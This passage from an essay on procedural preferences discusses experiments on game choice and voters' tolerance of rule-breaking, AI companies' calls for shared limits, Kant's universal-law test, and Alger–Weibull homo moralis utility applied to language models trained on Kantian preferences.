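People care about how an offer came about as well as how large it is. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied games decided partly by chance. In one, a random draw picked the offer, and players accepted a lopsided division more readily if the draw was unbiased. In another, players accepted and refused offers in much the same pattern whether the fair proposal available was an equal division or an unbiased lottery. A chess player who has to play Black three times in a row will probably also complain less if the colors were assigned by a fair lottery.

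Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019) point out in *Purely Procedural Preferences* that a player who refuses the outcome of a draw biased against her may be objecting to her lower expected payoff rather than to the procedure. To isolate a procedural preference, an experimenter has to hold expected results fixed.

Their own experiment tries to do this. Pairs of students divided 200 units, worth €6. The proposer could either split the units equally or keep 20 and give the responder 180. Because she couldn't propose to keep more than half, there was little to dispute. Most proposers offered the equal division, and most responders accepted whatever they were offered. Each session compared the ultimatum game with one of two other procedures. In the dictator game, the proposer's division is final, and the responder can only say whether she agrees with it. In the yes-no game, the responder accepts or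 refuses without seeing the offer.

The 352 students, all from the University of Jena, decided what they would do in each role under each procedure before learning which role they had. Each procedure was equally likely to count, but a student could offer 5 units (15 cents) to make sure the one she preferred counted if the computer picked her to decide. Students also guessed how many of four people in the other role would make each choice, and earned €3 for a correct guess.

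The most important evidence comes from the 140 students who acted the same way under both procedures and expected the other side to do so too. Proposers in this group always offered an equal split and expected everyone to accept, while responders always accepted and expected an equal offer. They should all have expected 100 units under either procedure, yet 59% preferred one of the procedures and 21% would pay for it.

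Surprisingly, of the 60 students in this group who compared the dictator game with the ultimatum game, 58% preferred the dictator game and 7% the ultimatum game. In the dictator game the responder can't refuse an offer, yet some of the students who preferred it were responders. The usual explanation was that nobody could end up with nothing. These responders had already decided to accept every offer, so they were asking to give up an option they didn't intend to use. Like Vera's wish for a metal detector, their preference was about what people could do, whether or not they did it.

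The weakness of the result is that a student can answer "four out of four" and still have doubts, because that is the best guess for anyone who thinks each responder is at least 80% likely to accept. A refusal in the ultimatum game would cost the proposer 100 units, so if she thinks the chance of refusal is 10%, that game is worth 10 units less to her than the dictator game. Her fee raises the chance of the dictator game from a half to one, which is worth 5 units to her, exactly what she pays. A proposer who thinks the chance of refusal is 15% would still answer "four out of four", but she should pay the fee out of self-interest alone.

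This explanation doesn't work for responders who always accept, because they know that nobody will refuse. A selfish responder would pay for the dictator game only if she expected better offers in it, but proposers were slightly more generous in the ultimatum game. The best evidence in the experiment for a preference that doesn't depend on results comes from only five of the 25 responders in this comparison, who offered to pay for the dictator game.

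Chlaß and colleagues also gave the students a test of moral judgement, which asks people to rate arguments for and against what a character in a story did. Students who relied more on arguments from equal rights were more likely to prefer one of the two procedures when choosing between the yes-no game and the ultimatum game. This counts against the idea that the choices were mistakes. But the links are tentative, because each analysis covered 21 to 42 people and the researchers, who call the analysis exploratory, removed variables that made no clear difference.

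The students' roles affected their preferences even though their expected results were the same. In this group, 43% of proposers but only 24% of responders preferred the yes-no game to the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game the responder sees the offer before answering, which gives her more information and more ways to respond than the proposer has. The yes-no game removes that advantage. Chlaß and colleagues suggest that people mind having fewer rights than an opponent more than they mind having more rights. If so, a player may sincerely want as much say as her opponent, whatever it does to the result, but care much less whether her opponent has as much say as she does.

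The experiment was not designed to measure the strength of such preferences. The fee was 5 units out of an expected 100, and nobody had to accept a worse division to get the procedure she preferred, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these students would have given up a win.

### Choosing a game without knowing one's side

*Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which participants recruited online played two simple two-player games six times each. In every round, they had an even chance of playing either role. The 301 participants who got that far then chose which of the two games to play six more times. They couldn't change the rules of either game.

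The games varied in fairness, efficiency and stability. A game counted as fair if both roles had the same total payoff across all possible outcomes. It counted as efficient if its payoffs were high, and the researchers raised them by doubling every number. A stable game had exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

Efficiency was by far the most popular feature. When people chose between a game with none of the three features and one that was only efficient, 86% chose the efficient one. Only 55% chose a game that was only fair over the plain one, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 72%, which is consistent with no preference. When both games were already efficient, 72% chose the one that was also fair. With 12 pairs of games, each comparison had only about 25 people.

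Since everyone was equally likely to have either role, these choices resemble choices behind a veil of ignorance. A selfish participant gains from doubled payoffs whichever role she gets, but fairness between the roles doesn't raise her expected payoff. The results are roughly what we would expect from people who care about money and not much about procedure. But the experiment is a weak test of whether people value fairness, because they may not object much to a lopsided game if they will play both roles, and nobody had to choose between a fair game and an advantage.

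The choices don't fit pure self-interest either. Players reached an outcome that paid something in 94% of rounds of the game that was only stable, compared with 49% in the plain game. Yet only 43% chose the stable game over the plain one, and the confidence interval included no preference either way. Zhong and colleagues suggest that six rounds may be too few for people to learn what a game is worth. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, the players may have had a poor theory of the rules and no unusual interest in them. So someone who chooses rules that pay her less may have a procedural preference, or may have misjudged what the rules would do.

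### When one's own party breaks the rules

Voters have more at stake, because rejecting a candidate who would bend the rules can help the other party win. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, measured what Americans would give up to avoid such a candidate. In 2018, each person in a nationally representative sample of 1,691 made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, with randomly assigned parties, policies, ages and professions. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as supporting fewer polling stations in areas that favour the other party, or saying that a governor should ignore court rulings by judges the other party appointed.

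Graham and Svolik use a utility function much like the additively separable one in which Vera's preference for drawing lots had a price:

$$u = -\sum_k a_k (x_k - y_k)^2 - \delta M$$

For each issue $k$, $x_k$ is the voter's favourite policy, $y_k$ is the candidate's, and $a_k$ is how much the issue matters to her. $M$ is higher for a candidate with an undemocratic position, and $\delta$ is how much she minds that. In this model, a voter who cares about democracy will still choose an undemocratic candidate if his opponent's policies are far enough from her own. The further apart the candidates' policies are, the more she gives up by rejecting him.

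On average, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. That drop would lose him any close race, but the parties and policies were random, so the average includes many odd pairings. In pairings like those of real elections, he lost only 3.5 percentage points. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1% of respondents supported their own party's candidate if neither candidate was undemocratic. If their own party's candidate was undemocratic, 54.8% still supported him, so he lost about 13% of his supporters.

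Graham and Svolik also measure how much voters would give up on policy for the sake of democracy. To avoid an undemocratic candidate, the typical voter would accept a candidate whose position is further from her own by about half the length of the scale on economic policy, or slightly less than half on social policy. She would not switch parties to avoid an undemocratic candidate.

Many voters chose the undemocratic candidate even when their party had nothing to lose. When both candidates came from the same party, the undemocratic one lost 13.3 points but still got more than a third of the vote. Some of his voters presumably preferred his policies. Most respondents had correctly rated such practices as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier, so few can have missed the problem. They also punished candidates more for extramarital affairs and underpaying taxes than for undemocratic practices.

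Voters may agree in a questionnaire that a practice is undemocratic and still have different ideas of what democracy requires. A study by Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen, which PoliSciData summarises, used a similar experiment in Poland and classified people by how strongly they endorsed norms such as minority rights and the rule of law. These differences affected whether people recognised undemocratic behaviour and punished it. A voter who thinks an elected majority should be able to overrule judges prefers different rules, like the man who thinks stalemate should be a win. She isn't sacrificing the rules for a win when she votes for a candidate who shares that view.

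### How much of the double standard is about results

Respondents in the American experiment were more lenient towards their own side. To measure this, Graham and Svolik replace $\delta$ with $\delta(1 - \pi)$ when the candidate belongs to the voter's party. The parameter $\pi$ ranges from 0, where the voter minds a breach equally whoever commits it, to 1, where she minds it only in opponents. They estimate $\pi$ at 0.48, so voters gave a breach by their own side about half the weight of one by the other side. Supporters of the two parties were about equally biased.

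How much a breach matters to these voters depends on who commits it, so their utilities need an interaction term, as Vera's did. About half of their concern for democracy may seem to come from the results they want.

That may be too harsh. One of the undemocratic positions was support for a redistricting plan that would give the candidate's party ten extra seats despite a decline in the polls. The plan breaks a rule, but it also gives one party more seats, which voters like if the party is their own and dislike if it is the other. Two voters could object equally to the breach and still respond differently because only one voter's party gains the seats. Part of the estimated bias could therefore come from what voters stood to gain, which belongs in the term for results. A cleaner test would use a breach that gave neither party an advantage, but politicians have little reason to commit such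 a breach.

Graham and Svolik also found evidence in a real election. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Absentee voters, who make up most of the state's registered voters, had already sent in their ballots. Graham and Svolik compared how support for the Republican candidate had changed since 2016 among absentee and election-day voters, using the absentee vote to estimate what would have happened without the assault. Voters punished Gianforte by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts. He won by 50.2% to 44.1%.

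These were real votes, with consequences for the people who cast them. But when a man attacks a reporter, people might turn against him simply because he is violent. The Montana result shows that partisans tolerated something they presumably disliked, though it is less certain that they disliked it as a threat to the free press.

### Disapproving and voting for them anyway

A voter who stays with her party after it cheats may still object to the cheating. Aarslew (2026), in *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, argues that votes are too coarse a measure to show this disapproval. In the first of three American experiments, about 5,000 people read about a party that had won an imaginary election in their state. Depending on the version they read, the party had won fairly, by spreading misinformation, or by fraud with postal ballots.

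When people read that their own party had cheated, the share who would vote for the other party at the next election rose by only 6.4 percentage points. But on a 100-point scale, their rating of their own party fell by 28 points and their rating of the other party rose by 8. When they read that the other party had cheated, their rating of it fell by 16 points, but they had rated it so low to begin with that it had less room to fall.

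A second experiment tested reactions to gerrymandering, in which a party redraws electoral districts to its own advantage, often legally. Gerrymandering led only about 2% of people to vote for the other side, and it weakened their attachment to their own party less than fraud did. In a third experiment, the report of gerrymandering appeared to come from either Fox News or MSNBC. People adjusted their feelings mainly when the channel leaned towards their own party, but the difference between the channels was small.

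Aarslew concludes that parties can't undermine elections with impunity. However, the ratings are weak evidence of how much anyone would sacrifice, because a supporter can give her party a lower rating and lose nothing. To punish it in the vote question, she has to accept an opponent's victory. She can consistently do the first and not the second, as in Vera's case.

Aarslew cites a study by Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022) in which partisans favoured giving elected leaders more discretion over democratic principles, but only when their own party held office. Riker would have expected this, because the value of a restraint on leaders depends on who the leaders are. But Aarslew also cites research on proposals such as election-day voter registration, in which ideas of fairness limited how far people favoured whatever would help their party.

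*Elitism versus Populism*, a study of American attitudes, reports that local elected officials seemed more concerned with their party winning the next presidential election than with opposing bans on their political rivals. The officials' attitudes differed little from the public's, although politicians might be expected to value the rules more, since they work under them every day and will sooner or later be in opposition. The study suggests strengthening the institutions that restrain majorities rather than relying on the attitudes of either group.

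### Breaking a rule because others will

Some people who are willing to break a rule would keep it if they thought their opponents would too. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025) tested this in Germany by correcting people's mistaken beliefs about how committed their opponents were to democracy. They were repeating an earlier experiment, with small changes to suit a multiparty country. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms was 0.19 among people who received the correction and 0.25 among those who didn't. The effect was slightly larger than in the original study.

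The correction gave people information about their opponents but no new reason to value democracy. So their willingness to break the rules seems to have come at least partly from expecting the other side to break them first. Vera's attitude is different, because her phone would be more useful to her if she learned that her opponents were all honest.

We can compare the two attitudes by how a person ranks four outcomes: everyone keeps the rule, nobody does, everyone except her does, or only she does. A person who cheats only in self-defence most wants everyone to keep the rule, whereas Vera most wants everyone else to keep it while she breaks it. But both would rather nobody kept the rule than be the only one to keep it, so we can't tell which of them someone resembles just from her refusal to keep a rule alone.

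Freitag and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, which is easier to change than what they would do after losing an election. Most of their respondents' willingness also remained after the correction. Those respondents may have preferred winning to following the rules, or they may not have fully believed what the researchers told them.

### AI companies that ask for limits on their own race

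The same ambiguity affects companies that ask for common rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. A few days earlier, according to Reuters, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules.

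Anthropic had loosened one of its own rules in February. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its systems become more capable, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that a new version dropped the pledge and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's February change shows only that it would rather have nobody pause than pause alone while a competitor is close behind. Someone in Vera's position would say the same, but so would someone who would gladly keep a rule that bound everyone. The change therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic wants a restraint for others that it wouldn't accept itself. The condition about its lead also shows that the company was more willing to pause when pausing was less likely to lose it first place, as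 Vera was more willing to vote for lots when a win was worth less.

On the charitable reading, each company believes that racing makes a disaster more likely, but that slowing down alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. A rule that applied to every company would solve this problem. The heater company whose directors lobby for a disclosure law while selling the faulty heaters may be in a similar position, although its customers could fairly ask why it doesn't tell them about the fault in the meantime.

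On the less charitable reading, the companies want rules that help them win. A rule that slows everybody equally keeps the leader in front. Hiring outside evaluators may be a small expense for a large company but a serious one for a new competitor. A national law may replace stricter local ones. A company can also gain goodwill by asking for a rule it doesn't expect any government to pass.

Neither reading requires a procedural preference, because a company that wants limits to prevent a disaster or to hold back its competitors wants them for their results. The readings differ over which result the company wants. Its competitors would also benefit from avoiding a disaster, but they would lose from a rule designed to keep them behind. A company may well want both results, and if a rule served both purposes, we couldn't tell from the company's support for it which one mattered more.

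The most useful evidence would come from a company whose position changes. If a company asks for a limit on the pace of development while it is ahead, and keeps asking after it falls behind, when the limit would fix it in second place, it can no longer be doing so to protect a lead. A company that began asking for a pause only after falling behind might be suspected of wanting time to catch up. Vera's support for majority rule is tested in the same way when she learns that the other two will always outvote her.

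The details of a proposed law can also help show whether a company wants fair rules or wants to win. A company might support AI rules in general and then ask for a size threshold just above its own largest system. If it supports a version that burdens it more than its competitors, it is less likely to be seeking an advantage. Its private requests to legislators are better evidence than its public essays, since an essay can endorse a rule without specifying whom the rule would hurt.

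A company's actions before any law exists are mainly evidence of its compliance preference. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry, and ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Keeping such a promise would show that a company accepts some restraint without a law. But admitting evaluators would probably set a company back much less than stopping work, so it would reveal little about whether the company would give up its lead. A stronger test would be whether the company followed the evaluators' advice to delay when a competitor was about to release a better system.

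## Kant's test: could everyone act on this preference under a shared law?

Vera wants everyone but herself to keep the phone ban. That wish fits into a single consistent ranking, and using her phone on Saturday was a sensible way to act on it, so if she did something wrong, it was not a mistake about how to get what she wanted.

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, a test he proposed in 1785, offers one explanation of what is wrong with conduct like Vera's. Taylor reads it as requiring people's object-level preferences to be consistent with their law-level ones. On this reading, Vera may pursue the title only in ways that fit the laws she would choose for everyone. Kant's own version applies to maxims, not preferences.

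### What Kant tested

Kant's formula of universal law permits you to act only on a maxim that you can, at the same time, will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle a person acts on. Lecture notes from Pomona College on a commentary by the Kant scholar Henry Allison give its general form: in a certain kind of situation, do a certain kind of thing to achieve a certain end. Vera's maxim might be "When I am playing in a tournament and nobody can see me, I will consult a chess program to win."

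A maxim can fail Kant's test in two ways. It leads to a contradiction in conception if nobody can coherently think of it as a universal law. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and he couldn't get a loan by making one. A maxim leads to a contradiction in the will if a world where everyone follows it is conceivable but nobody could will it. In *Groundwork*, Kant considers a man who doesn't help people in trouble. Everyone could live that way, but he will sometimes need help himself, and under his own law he would have no hope of getting it.

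Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three accounts of the contradiction in conception. On the logical account, universal false promising is inconceivable because promises to repay would no longer exist. On the teleological account, universal false promising would prevent promises from serving their natural purpose, which is to create trust. Korsgaard defends a practical account, on which the contradiction is between the law and the purpose of the person making the false promise. He intends to get money by promising to repay it, but if everyone acted on his maxim, such a promise would no longer get him money. In willing the law, he would therefore be willing that his own purpose be frustrated.

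She rejects the logical account mainly because it fails to rule out some violent acts, such as a parent killing babies that cry a lot at night in order to get more sleep. A custom such as promising can die out if everyone abuses it, but killing remains possible however many people do it. She objects to the teleological account because the wrongdoer may not share the purpose in question. He can answer that the world could do without promises and the trust they create.

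On the practical account, you imagine that your action is the standard way of achieving your purpose and check whether it would still work. An action fails the test if it works only because it is an exception. Korsgaard thinks this also explains one sense in which a wrongdoer uses other people as mere means, since the borrower's lie works only because other people are honest.

### Where Taylor's reading differs

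A preference doesn't specify what anyone will do. Vera and an honest player may have the same wish to win the last round, but their maxims differ because only Vera would use a phone to do it. Taylor partly addresses this by adding that people should pursue their object-level preferences subject to the law.

A more serious difference is where the law comes from. Law-level preferences depend on a person's tastes and desires, but according to Korsgaard, what you can will does not, because everyone must reach the same conclusions about duty. Suppose the member with the best chess program would gladly abolish the ban. His wish to win with a computer is consistent with the law he prefers, so it is unclear how Taylor's reading could condemn him for secretly using one while the ban is in force. Korsgaard's reading can condemn him, because his secret use works only while the other players refrain.

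Kant's test is less useful for deciding which rules to prefer. Hegel objected that a world without deposits involves no contradiction, so the test can't show that a man must return money someone has left with him. Korsgaard replies that the man wants there to be deposits, because he intends to profit from one. Similarly, anyone who enters a chess tournament to win the title must want there to be tournaments. This preference is inherited from wanting to win the title, so someone who never plays chess need not have it. A club also can't use the test to decide whether stalemate should be a draw or a win, because everyone could play by either rule.

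Korsgaard also stresses that, for Kant, wrongdoers contradict themselves only when they try to will their maxim as a law. This fits Vera, whose preferences form a consistent ranking. It also means she can ask why she should care about the test. The test rests on the idea that if her reason for acting is good enough, it must be good enough for anyone in her position. Kant defends that idea separately, by arguing that a free and rational will must act on laws.

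### Winning within the rules and by any means

An honest player's maxim could be "When I play chess, I will look for the best legal moves in order to win." This seems to pass Kant's test easily, because looking for the best legal moves is already the standard way to win. But no method works for everyone, since two players can't both win the same game.

*Kantian Ethics in Competitive Contexts* considers the worry that some interpretations of Kant's formula make most competition immoral. It argues that people may compete if they accept the rules as side constraints and value the activity for more than winning. They could value it for its own sake or for what it contributes to society, such as efficient production. Nguyen's striving players meet this condition. The boy whose school makes him play on the chess team doesn't, because he only wants to avoid losing in front of his team-mates. Yet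 he keeps the rules and tries his best, so it's hard to see what he has done wrong. To answer the worry, it may be enough to say that a competitor aims to have a chance of winning, and that honest play still gives her one when everyone else plays honestly.

Vera's maxim fails Kant's test because if everyone acted on it, there would be no title for her to win. Korsgaard's discussion of entrance examinations suggests this argument. If every applicant cheated, incompetent people would get in and colleges would find another way to choose. Similarly, if every player secretly used a program on a phone, tournaments would no longer show who was good at chess, and players would stop entering them. Vera would also lose her advantage over other players, but that alone doesn't make her maxim fail. A player who studies hard would have no advantage if everyone studied equally hard, and studying is not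 wrong.

"Win by any means" also covers drugging a rival's coffee, which would still physically work if everyone did it. Korsgaard discusses a similar case, murdering a better candidate for a job. If everyone did this, anyone who wanted the job would kill whoever held it. She argues that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it, so the murderer's purpose fails too. Similarly, Vera could hardly enjoy being champion if she expected the next challenger to drug her.

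This argument doesn't cover somebody who drugs an opponent purely out of hatred, because he wants nothing that has to last. Korsgaard admits that the universal-law test has difficulty with such cases, but she thinks another of Kant's formulas, which requires us to treat people as ends and never merely as means, handles them easily.

### Everyone but me

"Let the rules bind everyone but me" can't be a universal law, because if everyone were exempt, the rules would bind nobody. In the *Groundwork*, Kant observes that when we violate a duty, we still want the opposite of our maxim to remain the law, rather than wanting a law that exempts us. We only take "the liberty of making an exception in our own favor", perhaps just this once. In the terms used here, we have a law-level preference but no compliance preference.

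Kant concludes that we really recognise the rule as valid when we do this, but that doesn't seem to follow. A thief wants other people to respect property so that there will be something to steal, but he need not think the rule against theft has any authority over him. Vera's vote is slightly better evidence that she recognises the phone ban, because she was willing to have it enforced against her too.

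Vera might defend herself with a narrower maxim, such as "When the metal detector is broken, it is the last round and I need only a draw, I will consult my phone." Tournaments would easily survive if everyone followed this. Allison answers that nobody's maxims are really so specific. The Pomona notes question this, since people often excuse themselves by saying "just this once." Korsgaard's point that a maxim has to include the person's reasons supports a more convincing answer. The broken detector matters to Vera only because it means that nobody will catch her. If she states that reason, her maxim covers every occasion when she could cheat without being caught.

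Another kind of exception arises when competitors are already breaking the rule. "I will keep the rule as long as my rivals do" could be a universal law, and if nobody broke the rule first, everyone would keep it. Korsgaard concedes that Kant's theory is least helpful and least plausible when other people have already done wrong. Hughes (2019), in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, argues on broadly Kantian grounds that whether a business may break a law its competitors are breaking depends on the kind of law. Businesspeople must obey laws that directly define who may use which physical or financial resources, even if obeying them ruins the business. Fairness or self-preservation may justify breaking other kinds of law. On this view, a shopkeeper may not steal a rival's stock even if other shopkeepers steal, but he might be justified in opening on a Sunday if all his competitors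 ignore the law against it.

### Playing tennis when everyone else is at church

Some harmless plans also work only because most people don't follow them. A man plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings, when his neighbours are at church and the courts are empty. If they all came at ten for the same reason, the courts would be full. The Pomona notes give another example, a man who buys clockwork trains but never sells any. If everybody did the same, nobody could buy one. Similarly, a chess player may study an obscure opening because few of her opponents know it.

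Allison replies that these are not genuine maxims, because a maxim is a general policy and not a plan for a particular action. The tennis player's general policy is probably to play when the courts are likely to be free. If everyone adopted it, people would spread out over the week and he could still get a court. But somebody could consciously make it his policy to play at ten every Sunday, and it would be odd if that made playing then wrong.

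McCarty (2015) argues in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* that we can deal with all the familiar examples by formulating or testing the maxims properly. One method is to add a condition. The tennis player could resolve to play at ten on Sundays if few others want the courts then. He would stay at home in a world where many people wanted them, so his plan would not defeat itself.

A cheat could also try to pass the test by adding a condition. Vera might resolve to consult her phone only if her opponents are honest. McCarty claims that his reformulations don't let immoral maxims through in other cases, and there is good reason to think Vera's maxim would still fail. If everyone shared her policy, they would all cheat whenever they thought their opponents were honest, so nobody could count on having an honest opponent. The tennis player, by contrast, can announce his policy to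 the whole town and still benefit from it. The player with the obscure opening has to keep that opening secret, but preparing surprises works even though everyone knows that chess players do it.

The purpose matters as well as the conditions. The philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that "help the poor" can't be a universal law, because if everyone helped there would soon be no poor people to help. Korsgaard replies that the purpose of helping is to relieve poverty, so a world without poverty fulfils that purpose.

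### A utility function with a Kantian term

In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned this kind of reasoning into a utility function. They called an agent who has it *homo moralis*, by contrast with the self-interested *homo oeconomicus*. Let π(x, y) be the agent's own payoff when she does x and the other person does y. She maximises

$$u(x, y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x, y) + k\,\pi(x, x)$$

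The first term depends on what she gets, given what the other person actually does. The second depends on what she would get if the other person acted as she does. The weight k runs from 0, for a purely self-interested person, to 1, for someone who considers only what would happen if both acted alike. Unlike Kant's test, the formula allows people to trade off the two considerations.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Vera's preferences about the phone ban have this structure. Cheating alone is worth 5 to her, a clean tournament 3, a free-for-all 1, and being the only honest player 0. With a Kantian weight of k, her utilities are:

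| | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| The other cooperates | 3 | 5 − 4k |
| The other defects | 3k | 1 |

If the other person cooperates, cooperating gives her 3 and defecting gives her 5(1 − k) + k, which equals 5 − 4k, so cooperating is at least as good when k is at least 1/2. If the other person defects, cooperating gives her 3k and defecting gives her 1, so cooperating is at least as good when k is at least 1/3.

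Someone whose k is between these values would defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector. At k = 0.4, for example, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3.4 to her and cooperating is worth 3, while against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1. This happens because the Kantian term favours cooperation equally in both cases, but defecting gains her 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Most people who keep rules conditionally do the opposite, and would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates.

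The vote on the ban was a choice between 3 and 1, so Vera would have supported it whatever her k was. Her k mattered only on Saturday, when she would have left her phone at home if k had been at least 1/2.

The economist John Roemer's "Kantian equilibrium" leaves out the first term. In a symmetric game, where everyone has the same options and payoffs, each player chooses the action that would be best for her if everyone chose it. If people's efforts differ, they are in equilibrium when nobody would want to scale everyone's effort up or down by the same proportion. In the prisoner's dilemma, Roemer's players always cooperate, like agents with a k of 1. They have ordinary preferences but a different way of deciding how to satisfy them, so in Armstrong's terms the Kantian part belongs in the planner, while Alger and Weibull put it in the reward.

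### Why the Kantian term cannot choose a chess move

If a zero-sum contest is also symmetric, π(x, y) = −π(y, x). When both sides do the same thing, this becomes

$$\pi(x, x) = -\pi(x, x)$$

which is possible only if π(x, x) is 0. The second term of the formula is therefore 0 whatever the player does. Her utility is just (1 − k)π(x, y), and as long as k is below 1 she makes the same choices as a selfish player.

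Chess is symmetric if the players draw lots for White and a strategy covers both colours. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, two players with the same strategy each have an expected score of 0. A player with a strong Kantian concern will therefore attack the king just as hard as anyone else. If k is exactly 1, she has no reason to prefer one move to another, and every strategy is a Kantian equilibrium in Roemer's sense.

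The result also applies to cheating if the players care only about who wins. Each player expects 0 whether everyone is honest or everyone uses a phone, so the Kantian term doesn't favour honesty. Even a player whose k was 0.99 would use her phone against an honest opponent. The answer can change only if the players value something besides winning. Kant's test depended on this too, because Vera's maxim failed only when we considered that tournaments might disappear.

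We can include such a value by supposing that playing under a rule set is worth a to each player, apart from the result z. If both players act alike, z is 0 and each of them gets a. The utility of playing under that rule set is then

$$(1-k)(a + z) + k\,a = a + (1-k)\,z$$

This utility function is additively separable, with a law-level term and an object-level term. The Kantian weight shrinks only the object-level term. While the players stay within one rule set, a is fixed and the weight has no effect on their moves, but it can affect which game they choose. Suppose classical chess is worth 2 to each player and blitz is worth 1, and Vera knows a trap that gives her an expected result of 1.5 at blitz and 0 at classical. If she is selfish, she will propose blitz, which is worth 2.5 to her in total. If her k is 1/2, blitz is worth only 1.75, and she will propose classical chess.

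Bringing a phone also changes which game people are playing. Suppose a clean tournament is worth 2 to each player, that value is lost if anyone cheats, and Vera gets 3 from cheating an honest opponent. Against an honest opponent, honesty has a utility of 2 and cheating has a utility of 3(1 − k), so she will be honest if k is at least 1/3. If she didn't value the clean tournament itself, she would cheat at any k below 1.

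These calculations assume that the players are alike. If Vera is always quicker than her opponent, blitz is not symmetric. To use the formula, she would have to imagine that she was as likely to be the slower player as the quicker one, as she would behind a veil of ignorance.

### Whether such preferences could last

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a preference that makes people pass up gains can survive. Suppose a few cooperators appear in a population of defectors. If people meet at random, the cooperators nearly always meet defectors and get 0, while the defectors get 1 from each other. But if cooperators meet one another a fraction s of the time, perhaps because families stay in the same village, they average 3s, which is more than 1 if s is above 1/3. A few defectors among cooperators average 5 − 4s, which is less than 3 if s is above 1/2. These are the same thresholds as for k, so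 people who act as if others would do the same can prosper where others often act the same way.

Alger and Weibull (2018) report in their survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that evolution favours pure self-interest only if people's preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If rare types meet each other more often than they would by chance, evolution favours preferences that include a Kantian concern.

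If people can see each other's preferences, self-interest is unstable in almost every game, but spite may replace it. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. If both are self-interested, each gets a payoff of 16. If one is spiteful, and counts each unit the other gains as a loss of half a unit to himself, he fishes more. The other anticipates this and fishes less, so the spiteful one gets about 16.02 and the other gets 14.98. Spite can therefore spread while it is rare, although two spiteful people get only about 14.8 each. If both used Roemer's rule, they would fish less than the self-interested pair and get about 16.7 each. So a wish to do better than other people can raise a person's payoff even when nobody would choose it as a law for everyone.

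### Measuring and training the Kantian weight

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) estimated how much weight people give to this kind of reasoning from their choices in prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. In a trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money, which then grows, and the other decides whether to return some of it. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) reports a human benchmark of 0.10 for the Kantian weight, which is small but statistically significant. With that weight and no other concern for the other player, a person would always defect in the prisoner's dilemma above. But the same benchmark includes a weight of 0.24 for guilt, or dislike of being better off than the other player, and 0.16 for envy, or dislike of being worse off. People may therefore cooperate for reasons that have little to do with a shared law.

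Chen and colleagues also report results from giving these games to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The model played 18 scenarios in each of 50 sessions. Its estimated guilt was 0.67, nearly three times the human figure, but its Kantian weight was indistinguishable from zero. It cooperated a lot, and the payoffs had little effect on its choices. Its generosity did not come from considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Instructing it to use Kantian reasoning changed its average behaviour only modestly.

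Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, then trained one version of the model to act as a self-interested agent and another to act as *homo moralis*. They calculated each agent's best actions under various payoffs and trained each version on a few hundred examples with written reasoning. The trained models' estimated preferences moved towards the utility functions used to generate the examples.

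The two versions also differed outside the games. In one test, they answered questions about self-driving cars programmed to save as many lives as possible, even at the expense of their passengers. Both versions endorsed such cars, but the self-interested one was less willing to buy one if its family would be at risk, while the Kantian one gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. The self-interested version approved of the rule in general but favored an exception for itself, as Vera did. The purchases and the family were hypothetical, though.

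The Kantian version also became harder to trick into giving harmful answers, and its score on a test of this rose from 0.22 to 0.84. It was no less likely to make up facts. The improvement is useful, but a formula about payoffs in two-player games doesn't directly explain it.

The pricing experiment raises a sharper doubt about what the model learned. Two copies of a model repeatedly set prices as competing sellers. Lu and colleagues found that the Kantian version charged the least. When the prompt emphasised competition, it charged significantly less than the Nash equilibrium price.

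The formula predicts nearly the opposite if only the sellers' profits count. Suppose two shops each make 3 if both charge high prices and 1 if both charge low prices, while a shop that undercuts the other makes 5 and leaves it with 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with keeping prices high as cooperation. A Kantian shopkeeper with a k of at least 1/2 would refuse to undercut a rival who kept prices high, so customers would pay more. In a standard model of two sellers, if both charge less than the Nash price, either seller can increase both terms of the formula by raising its price.

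Kantian reasoning could lead to low prices if the customers counted as parties to the shared law, but then the sellers would be following a different formula. Perhaps the moral reasoning in the training examples taught the model a more general dislike of taking advantage of people.

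## Satisfying the wish to win when someone must lose

A chess player cannot use the Kantian formula to choose a move, and it is no more help to someone who has to serve both players. In the thread under Taylor's post, the reader who had asked about an AI aligned with both players objected that one of them still has to lose.

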